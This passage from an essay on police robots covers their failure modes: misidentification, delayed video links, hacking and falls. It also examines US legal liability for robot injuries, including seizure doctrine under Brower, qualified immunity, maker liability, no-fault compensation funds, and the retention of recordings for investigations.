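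Researchers should count each kind of force separately. If a robot with gas replaced an officer with a rifle, the number of uses of force would stay the same while the number of deaths fell. They should also count harm done with the robot itself, such as driving it onto someone, and injuries to officers and bystanders as well as suspects. And they should track the number of sieges, in case police start surrounding houses they would once have left alone.

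It would make sense to begin with unarmed robots, which many police forces already own. If officers use much less force when the robot at the door carries only a camera and a loudspeaker, arming it may bring little further improvement.

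## What goes wrong, and who answers for it

Even an unarmed robot can hurt people by falling on someone, blocking the only way out or sending its operator a misleading picture. In the United States, someone injured by a police robot may struggle to win damages, because courts protect officers from paying for mistakes that no earlier case has clearly ruled out, and hardly any cases have involved police robots.

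### Failures that have happened and failures that are only predicted

The most serious risk is probably that police use force on the wrong person. The operator may have a narrow view in bad light, or software may have labelled a phone as a gun. There seems to be no confirmed American case involving a robot, and the drone that fires its Taser at an airsoft player is hypothetical. Police dogs are the closest comparison, because they also use force at some distance from the officer responsible. In September 2017 a police dog searching for a male burglary suspect in St Paul, Minnesota, attacked Desiree Collins as she took out her rubbish, according to Police Magazine's *Judge Calls St. Paul Officer "Reckless" in Lawsuit Over K-9 Attack* (2018). Before using force, a robot operator should check who the person is with someone who can see them from another angle or has spoken to the suspect.

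Lost links are much more common. According to the NYPD, ground robots often have trouble transmitting video. A suspect can also disable a robot, as a man with a rifle did when he shot a robot dog during a siege in Barnstable in March 2024 (Police Magazine, *Massachusetts State Police Robot Shot During Barricade Incident*, 2024). Police who rely on one robot then lose sight of someone they know is shooting, so they need a second camera.

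A delayed link can be worse than a dead one because the operator may not notice the delay. Suppose the picture reaches her half a second late and her command to stop takes another half second to arrive. PackBot, one of New York's models, can travel at 5.8 miles an hour. At that speed it would go about 2.6 metres in that second, not counting her reaction time. That is far enough to hit a child stepping out of a doorway. The software should show her the delay and slow the robot as the delay grows.

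Someone could also take control of a robot. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, quoted by FindLaw, points out that a gun can misfire but can't be hacked. There is no publicly known case of anyone hijacking a police robot and hurting someone with it. As of 2021, according to Colledanchise, attacks on robots had been mostly physical and rather crude. In San Francisco, people covered one in barbecue sauce and wrapped it in a tarpaulin. But a software attack could spread between robots of the same brand, so one weakness might affect many police forces. Encryption and logins help, and officers should be able to cut the power without going through the software.

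Robots that misunderstand spoken orders are mostly a future problem, since officers steer today's machines with a controller. Colledanchise imagines a woman in Kansas who asks a self-driving car to take her blind father to Manhattan, a town in the same county, and the car drives him to New York. Software could catch this by raising an alarm when a journey takes much longer than expected. At a siege today, it is more likely that a commander says "don't go in" over a bad radio and the robot's operator hears "go in". The operator should repeat the order back before acting on it.

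The NYPD warns that its robots can fall on stairs, slopes and slippery floors or trip over cords, and that their joints can pinch fingers even when the power is off. It says sudden falls are rare. But Digidog weighs about 70 pounds, so officers should keep people off the stairs below it. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a government agency may eventually need to test and license police robots before companies can sell them.

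Civilian robots and drones have hit bystanders. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working in a university car park. Isaacs and colleagues mention drones that have fallen on people's heads, collided with cyclists and cut off the tips of noses. The NYPD passes on the manufacturers' advice to keep clear of its robots and give them the right of way. Officers can learn this, but a resident running from a gunman won't know it, so someone other than the operator should have the job of keeping people out of the robot's path.

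A robot can also work as police intend and still leave a wounded person without help. In Lubbock, the robot released gas into the room of a man a police sniper had already shot, but it couldn't treat his wound. New York's policy bars using its robots to provide health care or carry people, so an officer or a medic would have to go in. Before approving force, a supervisor should ask who would go in and how soon they could get there.

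### When an accident isn't a seizure

Suppose the robot at the flat injures the missing neighbour. She would usually sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. Claims about police force during a stop or arrest normally rest on the Fourth Amendment, so she first has to show that the police seized her.

In *Brower v. Inyo County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who fled police for about 20 miles in a stolen car and died when he hit a truck blocking the road. His heirs alleged that officers had put the 18-wheel truck across both lanes, unlit and behind a bend, and had aimed a police car's headlights to blind him. An appeals court ruled that police hadn't seized him, since he could have stopped at any time. The justices disagreed, because police seize someone when they stop him "through means intentionally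 applied", and they had put the truck there to stop him.

This definition leaves out pure accidents. The majority gave the example of an empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall. He probably has an ordinary injury claim but not a constitutional one, even if he is a wanted murderer running from the police. Four justices agreed about the roadblock but objected that the majority did not need to discuss accidents in a case about a deliberate act.

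If the robot slips on the stairs and lands on the neighbour, the case is much like that of the car with the bad brake. If the operator mistakes the neighbour for the gunman and sprays her, the police have probably seized her, because the act was deliberate even though they had the wrong person. They could still argue that the mistake was reasonable. In the St Paul dog case, the officer argued that he had been negligent but hadn't violated the Constitution. The judge said his actions were worse than negligent and called them reckless.

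It is harder to say what happens if the spray goes off by itself. In *Brower*, the justices didn't want to rule out a seizure when police mean only to hit a man with a gun but stop him by firing it accidentally. By the same reasoning, if the operator is pinning someone with the robot and a fault releases the spray, a court could well treat the spraying as part of the seizure. The same fault seems more like an accident if she is only using the camera to look around.

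The result is also uncertain if she sprays the gunman and the spray drifts into the neighbour's room. Several federal appeals courts have held that a bystander hit by a stray police bullet was not seized, and they might treat drifting spray the same way.

After an accident, the neighbour can still sue for negligence under state law. But many states limit claims against public bodies, often with short deadlines or a cap on damages. If she can show a seizure, she must also show that it was unreasonable, and even then she may lose.

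### Qualified immunity and the police dog

To overcome qualified immunity, the neighbour must show that the officer violated her rights and that earlier law had clearly established them. The doctrine has a fair purpose, since it seems harsh to make an officer pay damages for breaking a rule that nobody had announced. Isaacs and colleagues trace it partly to the danger and haste of police work, which matter less for an operator in a van.

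The difficulty is how closely an earlier case has to match. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a Vermont police sergeant who had twisted a woman's wrist at a peaceful sit-in and lifted her to her feet. A lower court had relied on an earlier case about wristlocks on protesters who were also passively resisting. The majority held that this wasn't enough. Precedent must define a right with a "high degree of specificity", and the court in the earlier case had only let a jury decide whether the force was excessive, without finding any of it unlawful. The majority also stressed that the sergeant had warned the woman before using more force. Three justices dissented, arguing that if the warning was the real difference, the majority was in effect demanding a factually identical case.

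Isaacs and colleagues describe *Baxter v. Bracey*, a 2018 appeals court decision in which a man lost his suit over injuries from a police dog. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down. This man had been sitting with his arms raised, and the court decided that the earlier case didn't clearly establish his right.

If a claim can fail because the person was sitting rather than lying down, lawyers defending an officer who used a robot could argue that the earlier case involved an officer's own hand, a different weapon or a less automated machine. Every new feature gives them another difference to cite. A court may also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated the Constitution, so the next person whom a robot injures in the same way still has no precedent to rely on.

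Judges could avoid much of this by focusing more on what the force did to the person than on what delivered it. If earlier cases clearly forbid officers to spray someone who has surrendered, a reasonable operator would hardly think that using a robot made it lawful. But *Zorn* makes it risky to rely on judges to take this view. A legislature could do more by creating a right to sue that qualified immunity doesn't limit. A state can do this for violations of its own law.

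### The operator, the approver, the city and the maker

The operator is the obvious person to sue if she chose to use the force. Her supervisor may be liable too, but only for his own conduct, such as approving the spray or failing to stop it.

An officer's liability can depend on how involved the officer was in the use of force. Law Commentary's *SWAT Team Had the Right to Partly Destroy Suspect’s House* describes a case in which deputies called in a tactical team that damaged a house. An appeals court gave the deputies immunity, partly because they had no "fundamental involvement" in what the team did. By that reasoning, an officer who merely asks for a robot is fairly safe from a lawsuit, while a supervisor who watches the video and unlocks the weapon is much more exposed. That could tempt supervisors to approve force in vague terms and avoid watching. A department can prevent this by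 requiring the person who approves force to watch.

Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable under Section 1983 for what their officers do. The neighbour would have to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, which can include a serious failure to train operators. A single decision by an official with the final say over policy can also be enough. So a rule that only the police chief may approve robotic force might make the city easier to sue, if local law gives the chief that final say.

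Officers rarely pay damages themselves because their employers usually do. After a 2008 tactical raid in Connecticut that killed a man, the towns involved agreed to pay his family $3.5 million, according to Police Magazine's *Court Rules No Immunity for Agencies Sued Over Fatal Connecticut Drug Raid* (2014). An appeals court later ruled that five towns' police departments couldn't use immunity to block claims over the raid. Such payments help the injured but do less to deter officers who know that taxpayers or an insurer will pay.

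The maker of the robot is a different kind of defendant. The neighbour could claim under state law that the robot had a defect or that a safer design was available. Isaacs and colleagues expect more lawsuits against makers if qualified immunity blocks claims against police, and think these could make parts of the industry unviable for a time. They sort the possible harms into three kinds, which would look like this at the flat:

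| What happens | Whom Isaacs and colleagues would hold liable |
|---|---|
| The operator maliciously sprays a man who has surrendered | The police, and possibly the maker if similar abuse was foreseeable and it never built a lockout |
| The robot malfunctions and runs into the neighbour | Usually the maker, but also the police if they used the robot for a job it wasn't designed for or where a fault was especially dangerous |
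| The robot carries out a proper task in a harmful way nobody predicted, such as trapping a man's hand while blocking a door | Perhaps both |

The example given for the second kind is the patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, where the platforms are narrow and people can fall onto the tracks. Even if the maker caused a malfunction there, the police chose where to put the robot.

### When the robot does more by itself

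Legal scholars generally expect responsibility for car crashes to move from the driver to the maker as the car takes over the driving. Someone using driver assistance may share the blame, but a passenger in a fully self-driving car does none of the driving.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest that giving a police robot more autonomy should perhaps increase its operator's liability. The case for reducing operators' liability for self-driving cars assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers. There is no similar evidence that robots are better than officers at judging whether someone is dangerous. Police who let a robot make such judgements have chosen to take the risk that it will be wrong, and the prospect of paying damages should discourage them.

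This is a good argument for making police departments liable, but a weaker one for blaming individual operators. A pilot whose department tells her to watch four drones at once didn't decide how much they would do by themselves. If one drone injures somebody while she is correctly watching another, the department should pay because it set her workload.

The Constitution can still apply when a police robot acts autonomously. Under *Brower*, police seize a person when they stop him with the very thing they set in motion to stop him. If officers send a robot to detain a man and its software makes it knock him over, a court could treat that as a seizure even though nobody ordered the blow. The police would have a stronger argument that the blow was an accident if they had sent the robot only to look for him.

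### Inferring fault, and paying people without a lawsuit

A person injured by a robot often can't prove what went wrong inside it. Several developers may have written its code, and its behaviour also depends on its sensors and the operator's commands. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem through the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a court may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, without knowing exactly how.

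Isaacs and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Bryan Casey to adapt this rule to robots. A court would use the data the robot recorded around the time of the accident to infer whether its code was faulty. If nothing suggested that the injured person had been careless, she would have an initial case against the maker, which could then produce evidence to clear itself. For example, if the records showed that the operator pressed "stop" two seconds before the robot hit the neighbour, and that the robot received the command but kept going, the maker would have to explain why.

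This works well for malfunctions but not for deliberate force. If an operator used the robot to spray a man who had his hands up, the data may show only that the robot worked properly. Investigators would still need to find out what she saw and why she sprayed him.

Isaacs and colleagues also propose paying injured people outside the ordinary courts. They base this on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in the 1980s. A tax on vaccines funds it, and people with certain injuries can claim compensation without proving fault. For police robots, makers and buyers would pay the tax, and a special court would decide claims for physical injuries and violations of constitutional rights. Qualified immunity wouldn't apply, because the claim would be against the fund. Regulators could set a higher tax on a robot with weak safety features or a history of successful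 claims.

They mention public insurance as an alternative, modeled on the US agency that insures bank deposits. Either scheme could be compulsory, or the law could offer companies some protection from lawsuits if they join. Payments would account for anything a victim won in court, so nobody would collect twice.

A no-fault fund is most attractive for people like the neighbour. If a robot falls on her, she needs her medical bills paid and may not care whether the tracks or the software failed. The fund is a poor fit when police injure a gunman deliberately and lawfully, because it would have to compensate him. If its rules excluded lawful force, its judges would have to decide whether the force was lawful, which is the kind of dispute the fund was meant to avoid. It would be simpler to limit the fund to malfunctions and bystanders at first, and leave disputes about deliberate force to courts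 with fewer immunity rules.

Paying compensation also doesn't establish who made a bad decision. A city could pay its share of the tax, let the fund settle claims and keep using its robots in the same way, so someone still needs to investigate each injury.

### What an inquiry needs

The police control most of the evidence. Suppose the man in the flat says his hands were up when the operator sprayed him, and she says he was reaching for his gun. Video could settle the dispute. A command log would show what she told the robot to do, when each command arrived and whether the robot carried it out. A record of who gave approval and when would show whom to question about the decision.

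New York's police keep a deployment log that names the operator and the officer who authorised the robot, but they keep no video, audio or sensor data from their tactical robots, even if a robot can record it. Anyone can request information about a deployment under the state's freedom of information law, but the NYPD says it couldn't provide recordings. An operator's body camera might show her hands on the controls or part of her screen, but that is a poor substitute for footage from the robot itself.

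Privacy is a good reason to delete recordings. These robots go into bedrooms and may film children, medicine bottles or people who have nothing to do with the siege. Once police have the video, they may find other uses for it. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that drones flying to emergencies shouldn't record on the way, because they pass over so many people going about their daily lives.

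Isaacs and colleagues disagree with the union about whether a drone should record on its way to a scene. They point out that a drone may hit somebody before it arrives, and that recording can deter misuse. They suggest recording the whole deployment, deleting the video after a fixed period unless it relates directly to an investigation, and requiring police to publish certain videos, such as those showing force. This seems better than New York's rule, as long as officers can't browse the recordings before they're deleted. An injury or any use of force should automatically stop the deletion.

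A police force that refuses to keep video could still keep records of the robot's commands, position, speed and signal strength. Isaacs and colleagues would put the fewest restrictions on device data that isn't connected to a person. These records wouldn't show whether someone had their hands up, but they could show whether the robot failed to stop when commanded, and they reveal very little about the inside of anyone's home.

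How long police keep recordings matters because people often sue late. In New York, someone generally has three years to bring a Section 1983 claim. If police delete all recordings after a month, an injured person may still be in hospital when the evidence is lost. Police should tell anyone injured by a robot that a recording exists and how to ask for it.

Investigators also need the robot itself. After a suspect shot a robot dog in Barnstable, Boston Dynamics replaced it and kept the damaged one for research. This was sensible, but if a robot had injured someone, handing it back would give the most important evidence to a company that the injured person might sue. An independent investigator should copy the robot's data and examine the machine first.

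Neither the police nor the maker should run the inquiry alone, and the independent, public reviews that Isaacs and colleagues propose would prevent that. Quarterly reports like those in the Massachusetts bill would help reviewers spot patterns, but they can't replace an investigation of a single injury. Reviewers need the power to demand records and question the operator, the approver and the maker's engineers. If the police chief approved the force, the chief should have to answer the reviewers' questions and should have no part in choosing the reviewers.
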